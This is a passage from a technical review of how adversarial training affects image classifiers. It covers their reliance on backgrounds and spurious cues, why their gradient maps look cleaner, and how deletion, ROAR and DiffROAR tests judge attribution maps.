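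Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, applied the same formula to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and called the result relative core sensitivity. Outlining the objects by hand would be expensive, so they used the hidden units of a robust ResNet-50 to find the regions. For each class they took the five units that contributed most to its score, and crowd workers judged whether each unit responded to part of the object or to something else. An image's core region is where the units judged to respond to the object are most active. Any bias in this method should favour robust networks, because the core regions are those such a network responds to.

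The first four columns below come from their results. The last is a recalculation explained after the table.

| Network | No noise | Noise outside core region | Noise on core region | Relative core sensitivity | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 85.42% | 78.69% | 48.21% | 41.7 | 69.4 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 budget 1 | 86.44% | 75.37% | 39.06% | 42.4 | 62.1 |
| ResNet-18, ℓ2 budget 3 | 80.81% | 72.81% | 48.04% | 31.3 | 60.8 |
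| ResNet-50, standard | 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 46.4 | 63.4 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 1 | 91.66% | 84.56% | 56.12% | 47.9 | 66.7 |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 3 | 81.98% | 76.90% | 56.26% | 30.9 | 67.0 |

Singla and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes ResNets more sensitive to spurious features, with the average score falling from 44 to 38. Only the networks trained at budget 3 account for this decrease; those trained at budget 1 score slightly higher than the standard ones. But noise outside the core region lowers the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained at budget 3 by only 5.1 points, compared with 7.8 for the standard network.

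The score falls anyway because it is calculated as if accuracy could reach 100%. The two accuracies of the ResNet-50 trained at budget 3 average 66.6%, so the largest possible gap under the formula is 66.8 points. But this network classifies only 82% of the images correctly without noise. If 82% is the ceiling, the largest possible gap is 30.8 points, and the observed gap of 20.6 is 67% of it. (The ceiling is approximate, since noise occasionally raises a network's accuracy.) When the scores are recalculated this way, adversarial training lowers the score of ResNet-18 but raises that of ResNet-50. These results therefore don't establish that ℓ2 training shifts reliance away from the core region.

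The RIVAL10 scores have less of this problem, because every network classifies more than 90% of the clean images correctly once it has its new linear layer. The more obvious worry with these scores is that networks trained on perturbed images might resist noise and so appear not to use a region that they do use. The denominator corrects for a general resistance to noise, but not for resistance that differs between object and background. The noise is also much larger than the perturbations these networks were trained on. Even the weakest noise, applied to only half of a 224×224 image, has an ℓ2 length of about 32, more than ten times the limit of 3 used in training.

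Moayeri, Pope and colleagues ran two further checks. First, they scaled the noise to the same ℓ2 length in both regions, so that the larger region did not receive more in total, and found nearly the same results. Second, they replaced the background with plain grey, and robust ResNets were again among the networks that lost the most accuracy. The second check supports the RIVAL10 result without using noise, but a grey background can also reduce the contrast around an object, and robust networks do badly at low contrast.

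ℓ∞ training lowered RFS, but in the later study it did not consistently lower relative core sensitivity. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to the scale of the spurious features, which they think is smaller with 1,000 classes than with ten whose backgrounds are very different. The ceiling problem could also explain why the two scores disagree.

### Photographs taken in homes

ObjectNet consists of photographs that workers took of household objects in their own homes, so it has no pasted objects or artificial noise. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet. This ratio was lower for the robust networks, while the same ratio for ImageNet-C, whose corruptions affect object and background alike, was roughly constant. They conclude that robust networks do worse specifically when the usual link between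 object and background is missing.

The comparison with ImageNet-C is a sensible control, but it covers only the noise, blur and digital corruptions and leaves out the weather group, which includes fog, where the robust ResNet-50 of Chen and colleagues did very badly. ObjectNet also varies object rotation and camera viewpoint. A chair photographed from above has an unfamiliar outline, so a network that relies more on shape could do worse on it even if it ignored the background.

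### A spurious cue that improves accuracy under attack

Moayeri and colleagues then tested whether a spurious feature can make a network harder to attack. They added a colour cue to CIFAR-10 by raising every value in one colour channel by 0.25. Most images from the first five classes became redder and most from the other five became greener, while a minority got the opposite colour. The ratio of majority to minority ranged from 1:1, where colour contained no information about the class, to 19:1. They trained ResNet-18 networks on these images with standard training, then attacked them on test images that had the same mixture of colours.

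Networks trained with a stronger correlation were more accurate on clean images, as expected, and also under attack. The difference in accuracy between networks trained with the strongest and weakest correlations was up to four times as large under attack as on clean images. A similar experiment with brighter and darker images gave the same result.

The colour cue helps because it is large compared with the attacker's budget. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can undo only about an eighth of a shift of 0.25. Removing the shift from all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image would take an ℓ2 perturbation of length 8, compared with the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used. The cue is a robust feature by their definition, although it has nothing to do with the object.

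These networks had standard training, so the experiment shows that using such a cue improves robustness, but not that adversarial training would lead a network to use it. In a further test with real backgrounds, the team fine-tuned adversarially trained networks, each on either Mixed-Same or Mixed-Rand images, and attacked each network on images of the same kind, using its original norm and budget. Backgrounds that matched the class raised accuracy for every network, nearly always by more under attack than on clean images.

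Both experiments count against the claim that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks rely on spurious correlations. Some spurious features are fragile, but others are harder for an attacker to change than the object. The improvement also depends on the correlation continuing to hold, because relying on colours or backgrounds would cause errors in a test set where they no longer matched the classes.

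*Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) examines the fragile kind of pattern on Waterbirds. It compares networks trained on adversarial perturbations, much as in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, with networks trained on images altered more realistically to change their class. The background correlation did more harm to the networks trained on adversarial perturbations. Neither method is adversarial training, so the result neither confirms nor contradicts the background gaps of robust networks.

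### How reliance on shape and on backgrounds can both increase

Robust networks classify images by shape rather than texture more often than standard networks do, and ℓ2-trained ones also lose more accuracy when the background changes. These findings are compatible because texture can belong to the object, as fur does, and shape can belong to the background, as in the large-scale layout of a band of sky above a band of green. Shape versus texture and object versus background together give four kinds of feature, and a network's reliance on each can change separately. The numbers below are invented to show how this could work.

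| Feature | Standard network | Robust network |
|---|---|---|
| Object's shape | 30% | 50% |
| Object's texture | 50% | 15% |
| Background's layout | 5% | 25% |
| Background's texture | 15% | 10% |

In this example, the total for shape and layout rises from 35% to 75%, and the total for the background rises from 20% to 35%. The robust network relies more on the object's outline but less on the object as a whole, because it has lost most of the information in the fur.

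Cue-conflict images have no natural background, so a cue-conflict score can't detect the change in background reliance. The background gap doesn't distinguish the layout of a scene from its texture. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) therefore scores shape bias separately from what it calls object focus, which is how well accuracy holds up when backgrounds come from other classes. The paper compares many image classifiers, including adversarially trained ones.

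Both changes are consistent with a preference for large areas of strong contrast, which small perturbations can't erase. The tests so far don't confirm this explanation for backgrounds. Researchers could check it by leaving the object intact and either shuffling patches of the background or smoothing away its fine detail. If it is right, ℓ2-trained networks should lose more accuracy than standard ones from the shuffling, but not from the smoothing.

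### Vision-language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks trained on ImageNet labels, and it may not apply to models trained on captions, such as CLIP. Studies disagree about how much CLIP relies on spurious features, even without adversarial training. Of the 42 networks Singla and colleagues tested, two CLIP transformers had the lowest relative core sensitivity, with scores of 12 and 14. When the scores are recalculated with each model's own accuracy as the ceiling, they are 38 and 42, still well below the 63 of a standard ResNet-50. *From What to How* (2025), however, finds CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, though worse with ambiguous words and with text inside images. It measures how well a model's scores separate real examples of a class from misleading images, whereas Singla and colleagues measure the effect of noise, so both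 results can be correct.

Researchers now also train CLIP adversarially. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) applies adversarial training from the start, with perturbations that push the model towards matching an image with the wrong caption. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) fine-tunes an existing CLIP model, using detailed captions instead of class labels to guide the attack. Captions could change the role of the background. If the correct caption is "a cow in a meadow", the model has to recognise the grass too, so adversarial training directly encourages it to preserve robust features of the grass. The model might then use those features even when the task is only to detect a cow, or the caption might help it to represent cow and meadow separately. The ResNet results do not show which happens, but testing these models on images with swapped backgrounds could.

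## Why gradient maps of robust models look cleaner

Altered test images show what a network relies on across a whole dataset, while an attribution map is meant to show what it relies on for one prediction on one image. A gradient map is an attribution map that plots the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. For a standard network it looks like random noise, but for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture it traces the outline and main parts of the object. Tsipras and colleagues described this in 2018 as an unexpected benefit of robustness, since nothing in the training objective concerns explanations.

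Researchers call such gradients "perceptually aligned". *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) points out that the term covers several observations. It can mean that a single map highlights relevant parts of the image, that repeatedly following the gradient turns an image into a recognisable picture of another class, or that averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image produces sharper maps.

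### Four gradient maps

Let f(x) be the score of the predicted class for image x, before the softmax. The most common gradient-based maps are:

$$\text{Plain gradient}=\nabla f(x),\qquad \text{Gradient}\times\text{input}=x\odot\nabla f(x)$$

$$\text{SmoothGrad}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla f(x+\xi_i)$$

$$\text{Integrated Gradients}=(x-u)\odot\int_0^1\nabla f\big(u+t\,(x-u)\big)\,dt$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Each ξ is an image of random noise, and u is a baseline image, often plain black.

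The maps can disagree even in simple cases. In the earlier example of a lush meadow, greenery added min(g, 1) to the "cow" score, and the plain gradient missed it because g was 5. Gradient times input misses it too, and so does SmoothGrad unless the noise is strong enough to push g below 1. Integrated Gradients averages the derivative as g goes from 0 to 5. The derivative is 1 on the first fifth of that path and 0 on the rest, so the greenery gets 5 × 0.2 = 1, which is how much the score falls when the greenery is removed. In general, the values in an Integrated Gradients map add up to f(x) − f(u), so they depend on the baseline u. Starting from g = 2 would give the greenery 0.

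To draw a gradient map, Lunk and colleagues take the largest absolute derivative among the three colour channels at each pixel and rescale the results to run from 0 to 1. This removes the gradient's signs and overall size, so a cleaner map means that the gradient's pattern across pixels has changed. The gradient can become sparser, with most of its total magnitude in a few pixels, or better aligned with the image, so that its structure resembles the photograph's.

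### Why ℓ∞ attacks favour sparse gradients

In a linear classifier, the gradient is the list of weights w. Suppose the loss is an increasing function h of −y wᵀx, as the logistic loss is. An ℓ∞ attacker moves every input value by ε in the direction that hurts most:

$$\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;-y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta)=-y\,w^{\top}x+\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$$

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}h\big(-y\,w^{\top}(x+\delta)\big)=h\big(\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1-y\,w^{\top}x\big)$$

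The added term, ε times the ℓ1 norm of the weights, is the same penalty that removed the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. It therefore also makes a linear classifier's gradient sparse, whereas the Euclidean penalty from an ℓ2 attack doesn't push small weights all the way to zero.

Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, analyse how this works during training. They define a feature's strength as the average of the label y times the feature's value, after centring the feature between the two classes. They prove that if a group of features is independent of the others given the label, and the group's average strength is below ε, a training step on average shrinks the group's weights overall. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, with strength 0.02 and ε = 0.04, the attack pulls each weight towards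 zero at least twice as hard as the data pull it away. A weight that is exactly zero still grows at first, so the weights of weak features end up hovering near zero. The theorem covers only a single step, because the final weights are harder to analyse.

Sparse weights give sparse Integrated Gradients. For a model that applies one smooth function H to wᵀx, the integral has a closed form:

$$\text{Integrated Gradients}=\big[H(w^{\top}x)-H(w^{\top}u)\big]\,\frac{(x-u)\odot w}{w^{\top}(x-u)}$$

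Each input's share of the total change is proportional to its contribution to the weighted sum, so an input with zero weight gets no share.

*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* also proves a result about stability, meaning that a small change to the image should change the map only a little. For one-layer models, standard training with a penalty on unstable Integrated Gradients is equivalent to ℓ∞ adversarial training. The penalty applies Integrated Gradients to the loss, with the original image as the baseline and the worst nearby image as the input, and sums the absolute values of the contributions. Under the worst attack every contribution raises the loss, so this sum equals the increase in loss that the attack causes. Adding that increase to the ordinary loss gives the adversarial loss. This definition of stability is narrower than one that compares two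 maps of the predicted class, and the proof doesn't cover deeper networks.

Chalasani and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on handwritten digits and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. ℓ∞ adversarial training made attributions sparser with little or no loss of clean accuracy, even when they were computed with DeepSHAP, a different attribution method. They compared adversarial training with standard training plus an ℓ1 penalty on the weights. The penalty worked almost as well in logistic regression but was much less effective in the convolutional networks at the same accuracy, so sparse weights don't explain the sparse maps of deep networks.

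### A theorem for two-layer networks

A deep network's gradient differs from image to image, but the linear calculation still holds approximately for small attacks. A small ℓ∞ attack of size ε can change the score by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient at that image, so training against the attack should favour gradients with a small ℓ1 norm. Lunk and colleagues prove a version of this for two classes and networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero.

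Their objective has three parts: the loss on clean images, the average largest shift towards the wrong class that the budget allows, and a penalty on large weights. They call it loosely equivalent to adversarial training, which minimizes the loss on attacked images instead. The two are exactly equivalent only for certain loss functions.

The theorem applies as the numbers of training images and hidden units grow without limit while the budget and the weight penalty shrink to zero at matched rates. For example, a network trained on n images can have n hidden units, with the budget and the penalty both set to n^(−1/3). A subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest achievable expected loss. Among all classifiers with that loss, it has the smallest sum of the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient and a multiple of the Barron norm. The Barron norm is roughly the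 smallest total squared weight that a very wide two-layer network needs to represent the function.

This selection matters only if several classifiers tie for the lowest loss. Under the theorem's assumptions, cross-entropy allows no ties, because it is strictly convex in the score and data can occur anywhere in the input space. The best function is therefore unique, and its gradient norm cannot influence the choice. With the absolute error |f(x) − y|, ties can occur where both labels are equally likely, as they are in one square of the paper's toy dataset. Standard training produced a boundary that oscillated wildly through this square. Adversarial training with ℓ∞ attacks produced a boundary with long stretches parallel to the axes, where the gradient has only one non-zero component. With ℓ2 attacks, the boundary ran roughly diagonally.

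The measurements on photographs use cross-entropy and fixed budgets, so they test the underlying idea more than the theorem itself. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and also measured the public ImageNet ResNet-50 models of Salman and colleagues. On both datasets, a larger ℓ∞ budget gave gradients with a smaller ℓ1 norm and more components below a fixed threshold. Counting small components partly measures the gradient's overall size, since a uniformly smaller gradient also has more of them. The team therefore used the Hoyer sparsity too, which doesn't depend on scale. For a gradient v with d components it is

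$$\text{Hoyer}(v)=\frac{\sqrt d-\|v\|_1/\|v\|_2}{\sqrt d-1}$$

The score is 0 if all components have the same magnitude and 1 if only one is non-zero. It rose with the ℓ∞ budget on both datasets. In ResNet-18 it hardly changed with ℓ2 training, and fell slightly at larger budgets, as the ℓ1 explanation predicts. Most components of the robust gradients are very small, but very few are exactly zero, so the gradients are not strictly sparse.

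For two-layer networks that distinguish frogs from ships, the gradient maps had a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the paper's own objective. These values are low. A list of 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, would score about 0.21. Noise can therefore be as sparse as a robust network's map, so sparsity alone cannot make a map trace an object.

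### Alignment and distance to the decision boundary

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain why the gradient resembles the image itself. They define the robustness ρ of a classifier at x as the ℓ2 distance to the nearest image with a different prediction. Alignment measures how far the image points in the direction of its own gradient:

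$$\alpha(x)=\frac{|x^{\top}\nabla f(x)|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|_2}$$

For a two-class linear classifier with weights w and no constant term, the distance from an image x to the boundary is |wᵀx|/‖w‖₂. The gradient is w, so this distance equals the alignment between the image and the gradient. Moving the boundary further from the image therefore requires a gradient that points more nearly along the image.

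The same argument works for a ReLU network without bias terms. Doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles such a network's scores, which implies that f(x) = xᵀ∇f(x), so the gradient-times-input map adds up to the whole score. If f is the difference between the scores of the top class and the nearest competing class, the alignment therefore equals the distance to the boundary as estimated from the gradient. Real networks have biases, and for them Etmann and colleagues prove only that the estimated distance is at most the alignment plus a term that depends on the biases. If that term is small, a robust network must have well-aligned gradients, but a network with well-aligned gradients may not be robust.

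The theory requires only a small alignment between an image and its gradient. A 224-pixel image with every value near 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194. If the nearest decision boundary is at an ℓ2 distance of 3, the cosine of the angle between the image and its gradient has to be only 3/194, or about 0.015. This is more than expected by chance in so many dimensions, but would hardly be visible as an outline.

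Etmann and colleagues tested the link between robustness and alignment by penalising the squared gradient of the loss instead of training on attacked images. They varied the penalty's strength to produce networks of different robustness, then used three attacks to measure how far 1,000 images were from each network's decision boundary. In ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, median alignment rose with median robustness. On handwritten digits, it rose at first and then levelled off.

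Alignment also depends on how the image is stored, including its colour space and normalisation. In a picture of a digit, the black background is stored as zero, so derivatives there add nothing to the product in the numerator, even if the network uses the absence of a stroke as evidence.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays. Srinivas and colleagues model this part as a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Turning a dog's head slightly moves the picture along the surface, while adding static moves it off. A gradient along the surface consists of changes that could occur between real photographs, so it should look like part of a picture.

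Their first theorem relates this property to robustness. For very small random noise, the change in the score is the gradient times the noise. The share of the mean squared change that comes from off-manifold noise therefore equals the share of the gradient's squared length that lies off the manifold. So a network is mostly insensitive to off-manifold noise if and only if its gradients lie mostly along the manifold. These two conditions are nearly the same, so the explanation depends on whether adversarial training reduces sensitivity to off-manifold changes in particular.

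Srinivas and colleagues give a plausible reason but no proof. A penalty on the gradient applies equally in all directions. The network must respond to changes along the manifold to tell the classes apart, so reducing that sensitivity lowers accuracy. Off-manifold sensitivity doesn't improve accuracy on clean images, so training can remove it without lowering accuracy. The argument holds exactly for a linear model with a squared penalty on the weights, where the best weights are a weighted sum of the training images and the gradient therefore lies in the subspace the images span. The proof relies on the squared penalty, so it doesn't extend to the ℓ1 penalty from ℓ∞ attacks, which can favour sparse weights outside that subspace.

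Experiments tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks made robust in several ways, including ℓ2 adversarial training. An autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, estimated the manifold's directions at each image. With little or no robust training, the networks were more sensitive to noise off the manifold than along it. As training put more weight on robustness, off-manifold sensitivity fell while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. With still stronger robust training, both fell and accuracy dropped sharply.

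Srinivas and colleagues compared the gradients with the output of a diffusion model, an image generator that can estimate which pixel changes would make a picture more typical of the data. This similarity also peaked at intermediate robustness and then declined, so a larger budget doesn't always produce a more natural-looking map. The gradients of ℓ2-trained networks became more similar to the diffusion model's output, but Lunk and colleagues found no increase in sparsity after ℓ2 training. This suggests that similarity and sparsity have at least partly separate causes. Because the diffusion model is only a substitute for an ideal classifier, similarity to it shows that a gradient looks like natural image structure, which is weaker evidence about what a classifier should use.

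Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which is independent of the class. They prove a second theorem, that the gradient of an ideal classifier is zero on the distractor. When they added an uninformative letter "A" to pictures of digits, a standard network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

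In ImageNet, the background often predicts the class, so this definition counts it as signal. Srinivas and colleagues accept that a dataset with many varied classes may have no distractor at all, in which case even an ideal classifier's gradients might highlight everything. Their theory therefore predicts gradients that look like parts of photographs, but those parts need not belong to the object. This fits the evidence that ℓ2-trained networks depend more on backgrounds.

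### Clean gradients without adversarial training

If robustness itself produces aligned gradients, other ways of making a network robust should produce them too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested this with randomised smoothing, which averages the network's outputs over many copies of an image, each with random noise added. The averaged prediction provably stays the same within some distance of the image, which adversarial training cannot guarantee.

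Kaur and colleagues used an ImageNet ResNet-50 trained on images with added noise of standard deviation 0.5, and estimated each gradient by averaging over 20 noisy copies. They then changed images along the gradient towards a chosen class, by up to 40 in total ℓ2 distance. The results resembled the target class, much as they did for an adversarially trained network, while a standard network produced what looked like noise. Stronger smoothing tended to produce a single object, and weaker smoothing scattered the object's features around the image. They judged the images by eye, and an image built up over many steps is easier to recognise than a single gradient map.

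*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022) offers a mathematical reason for this result by deriving a gradient-alignment term from how the training loss changes as the noise increases.

In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) tested whether aligned gradients also lead to robustness by training classifiers with an added objective that directly rewards them. These classifiers became considerably more robust, and robustness increased as alignment improved.

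### Stability and feature-map smoothing

A sparse map can still be unreliable if small changes to the image alter it. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured sparsity and stability together and tried to improve both by adding a smoothing block to the network. After the first convolutional or residual block, the smoothing block blurs each channel with a small Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original activations. They reasoned that a gradient map is stable if the gradient varies slowly as the image changes, and that blurring should remove some of the abrupt variation.

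The comparison covered standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with the smoothing block. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only 1/255 on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. The Gini index measures sparsity, from 0 for an even map to almost 1 for a map with a single non-zero value. Normally distributed noise would have a Gini index of about 0.41. Lower values of relative output stability, explained below the table, are better.

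| Dataset and map | Gini, standard | Gini, adversarial | Gini, with smoothing | Output stability, standard | Output stability, adversarial | Output stability, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, plain gradient | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| CIFAR-10, plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| ImageNette, plain gradient | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
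| Fashion-MNIST, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 7.26 | 9.19 | 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 4.25 | 4.48 | 4.36 |
| ImageNette, Integrated Gradients | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 5.56 | 5.60 | 5.57 |

Adversarial training made every map sparser, though only slightly on ImageNette, where the perturbation budget was small. It worsened output stability in all six comparisons. Adding the Gaussian block recovered part of the loss, but standard training still scored best of the three each time. (A second table in the paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with the Gaussian block, which would be better than standard training.) On ImageNette, blocks with a mean or median filter scored better than standard training. Clean accuracy on ImageNette fell from 96.3% with standard training to 70.8% with adversarial training and 66.6% with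 the Gaussian block.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that robust networks' maps can change even when the output barely does. Part of this result may come from the formula for relative output stability:

$$\mathrm{ROS}=\max_{x'}\frac{\big\|\,(\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\,\big\|}{\max\big(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\;c\big)}$$

Here φ is the map, z is the list of class scores, c is a small constant and x′ is a nearby image with the same predicted class. Adversarial training is designed to keep the output steady, which makes the denominator smaller. If it halved the relative change in the map but cut the change in the scores to a quarter, the measure would double even though the map had become more stable. The numerator also divides by each value of the map, so the many near-zero values in a sparse map can produce very large ratios. When the team instead added noise to images and compared the maps directly,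 the maps from adversarially trained networks were more stable than those from standard networks, and smoothing improved them further.

In a user study, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated plain gradient maps for 20 images from Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 without knowing which network had produced each map. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision was 2.08 for standard training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with smoothing. The average ratings for trust in the classification were 2.02, 3.08 and 3.14, in the same order. When participants saw all three maps side by side, 58% found the smoothed network's map easiest to understand, 27% chose the adversarially trained network's and 15% chose the standard network's.

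The ratings show that people prefer these maps. Participants did not predict how a network would respond to a changed image, so the study cannot show that they understood the network better. Checking whether the network uses the highlighted pixels requires a separate test.

### Smoother functions and different features

Robust networks also produce clean maps for classes that are not in the picture. Lunk and colleagues took a photograph of a hummingbird and computed the gradients of the "goldfish" and "tennis ball" scores. The standard network's maps were noisy, while the robust networks' maps were sparser and more structured, as they had been for the correct class. A clean map is therefore not a sign that the network has found good evidence for that class.

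SmoothGrad gives a more general reason for caution. The average of the gradients over all possible noise is the gradient of the averaged score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla f(x+\xi)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[f(x+\xi)\big]$$

Apart from sampling error, a SmoothGrad map of a standard network is the plain gradient map of a smoothed version of that network. It usually looks sharper than the original network's gradient map, even though no further training has changed the weights or hidden units.

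The gradient can change a lot while reliance barely changes. Suppose that a patch of brightness b, between 0 and 1, contributes b + 0.1 sin(100b) to a class score. The derivative is 1 + 10 cos(100b), which swings between −9 and 11 with small changes in brightness. In a picture with many such patches, the gradient map would look like static. Averaging the score over brightness noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 leaves a derivative of about 1 everywhere, so the map becomes smooth. But darkening the patch from 1 to 0 lowers the score by nearly the same amount in both cases, 0.95 before smoothing and 1 after.

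Tests on altered images show that adversarial training changes which features a network uses, so smoothing cannot be its only effect. But adversarial training also penalises ripples in the network's output, because an attacker can exploit them. Removing these ripples would make the gradient map cleaner even if the network still relied on the same patches.

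## Whether the highlighted pixels are the ones that matter

A clean gradient map can still mark the wrong pixels. One way to check is to remove the pixels the map ranks highest and measure how much the network's output changes. But images with missing pixels look unlike anything in the training data, and retraining the network to avoid this changes what the test measures.

### Deletion and insertion

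The deletion test blanks out an image's pixels, starting with those ranked highest by the map, and records the probability of the predicted class after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve. If the probability falls steadily from 0.9 to 0 over the first fifth of the steps and then stays at 0, the area is 0.09. A low score is better because it means the probability fell early. The insertion test starts from a blank image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high score is better. In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) changed 448 pixels at each step, which makes 112 steps for a 224 × 224 image.

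Both tests assume that a blank pixel carries no meaning. But in a photograph of a burning match, dark pixels are part of the evidence, and scattered blank pixels create edges that no photograph contains. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The damaged images therefore still contained most of the information about the class, and the original network failed mainly because they were so unlike the images it was trained on.

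The tests can also miss a feature when the image contains more of it than is needed for the same score. In the earlier example of a cow in a lush meadow, deleting four fifths of the green would leave the "cow" score unchanged, even though the network uses the green.

### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain", in which the network being tested has learned from damaged images:

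1. Train a network and compute its attribution map for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the highest-ranked pixels (10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of them) with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture from random weights on the damaged training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. The lower the accuracy, the better the map.
5. Repeat the training five times, and compare the result with a random ranking of the pixels and with a simple edge filter, neither of which depends on the network.

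On ImageNet and two smaller sets of food and bird photographs, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients did worse than the random ranking at every fraction, and SmoothGrad did no better than random. Two variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad with each gradient squared before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels.

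That difference in shape may explain much of the ranking. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compares two ways of removing pixels that use no information about any network. One removes scattered pixels and the other removes a single rectangle of the same total area. The table shows accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species.

| Share of pixels removed | Scattered pixels | One rectangle |
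|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

A missing pixel is easy to infer from its neighbours, but a missing rectangle can hide the whole bird. ROAR would therefore rank the random rectangle far above the random pixels, although neither contains any information about a network. Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps. Blurring cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already found that smoothing one method's maps improved their ROAR score on CIFAR-10.

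A variant called ROAD avoids most of the computation that retraining requires. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023), a survey, puts the reduction at 99%. But blurring improved ROAD scores too, in 78 of 81 comparisons. The survey also notes that ROAR can rank the same methods differently depending on whether the most or the least relevant pixels are removed first.

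In a paper they revised for a 2026 workshop, Song and colleagues tested only ordinary networks. Their result still matters for robust networks, whose maps have more visible structure. A robust network's map could get a better ROAR score just because its highest-ranked pixels are close together.

### Comparing the top pixels with the bottom ones

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, adapted ROAR to compare standard and robust networks. Their measure, DiffROAR, uses the plain gradient to rank the values in each image by absolute size. It then builds two new datasets, one that keeps only the top-ranked k% and one that keeps only the bottom-ranked k%, with everything else set to zero. A new network learns from each dataset, and the score is the difference in their test accuracies:

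$$\mathrm{DiffROAR}(k)=\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{top }k\%\text{ kept})-\mathrm{accuracy}(\text{bottom }k\%\text{ kept})$$

A positive score means the pixels with large gradients are more informative about the class than those with small gradients. A random ranking scores zero on average, and so does any ranking at k = 100%, where both datasets contain the full images.

Shah and colleagues trained fully connected networks with two hidden layers on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion-MNIST. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which has 80,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes. For each dataset they compared standard training with adversarial training at several ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets.

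| Dataset | Standard network | Robust networks |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Positive | Positive, about 10 to 30 points higher at k = 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | About the same as a random ranking at most k | Positive |
| CIFAR-10 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | Negative for k below about 40% | Positive |

A negative score means that new networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. On all four datasets, training with a larger perturbation budget gave a higher score. The pattern also held for other architectures. At k = 20%, a standard DenseNet-121, Inception-v3 and VGG-11 scored roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, while versions trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 6/255 each scored about 15.

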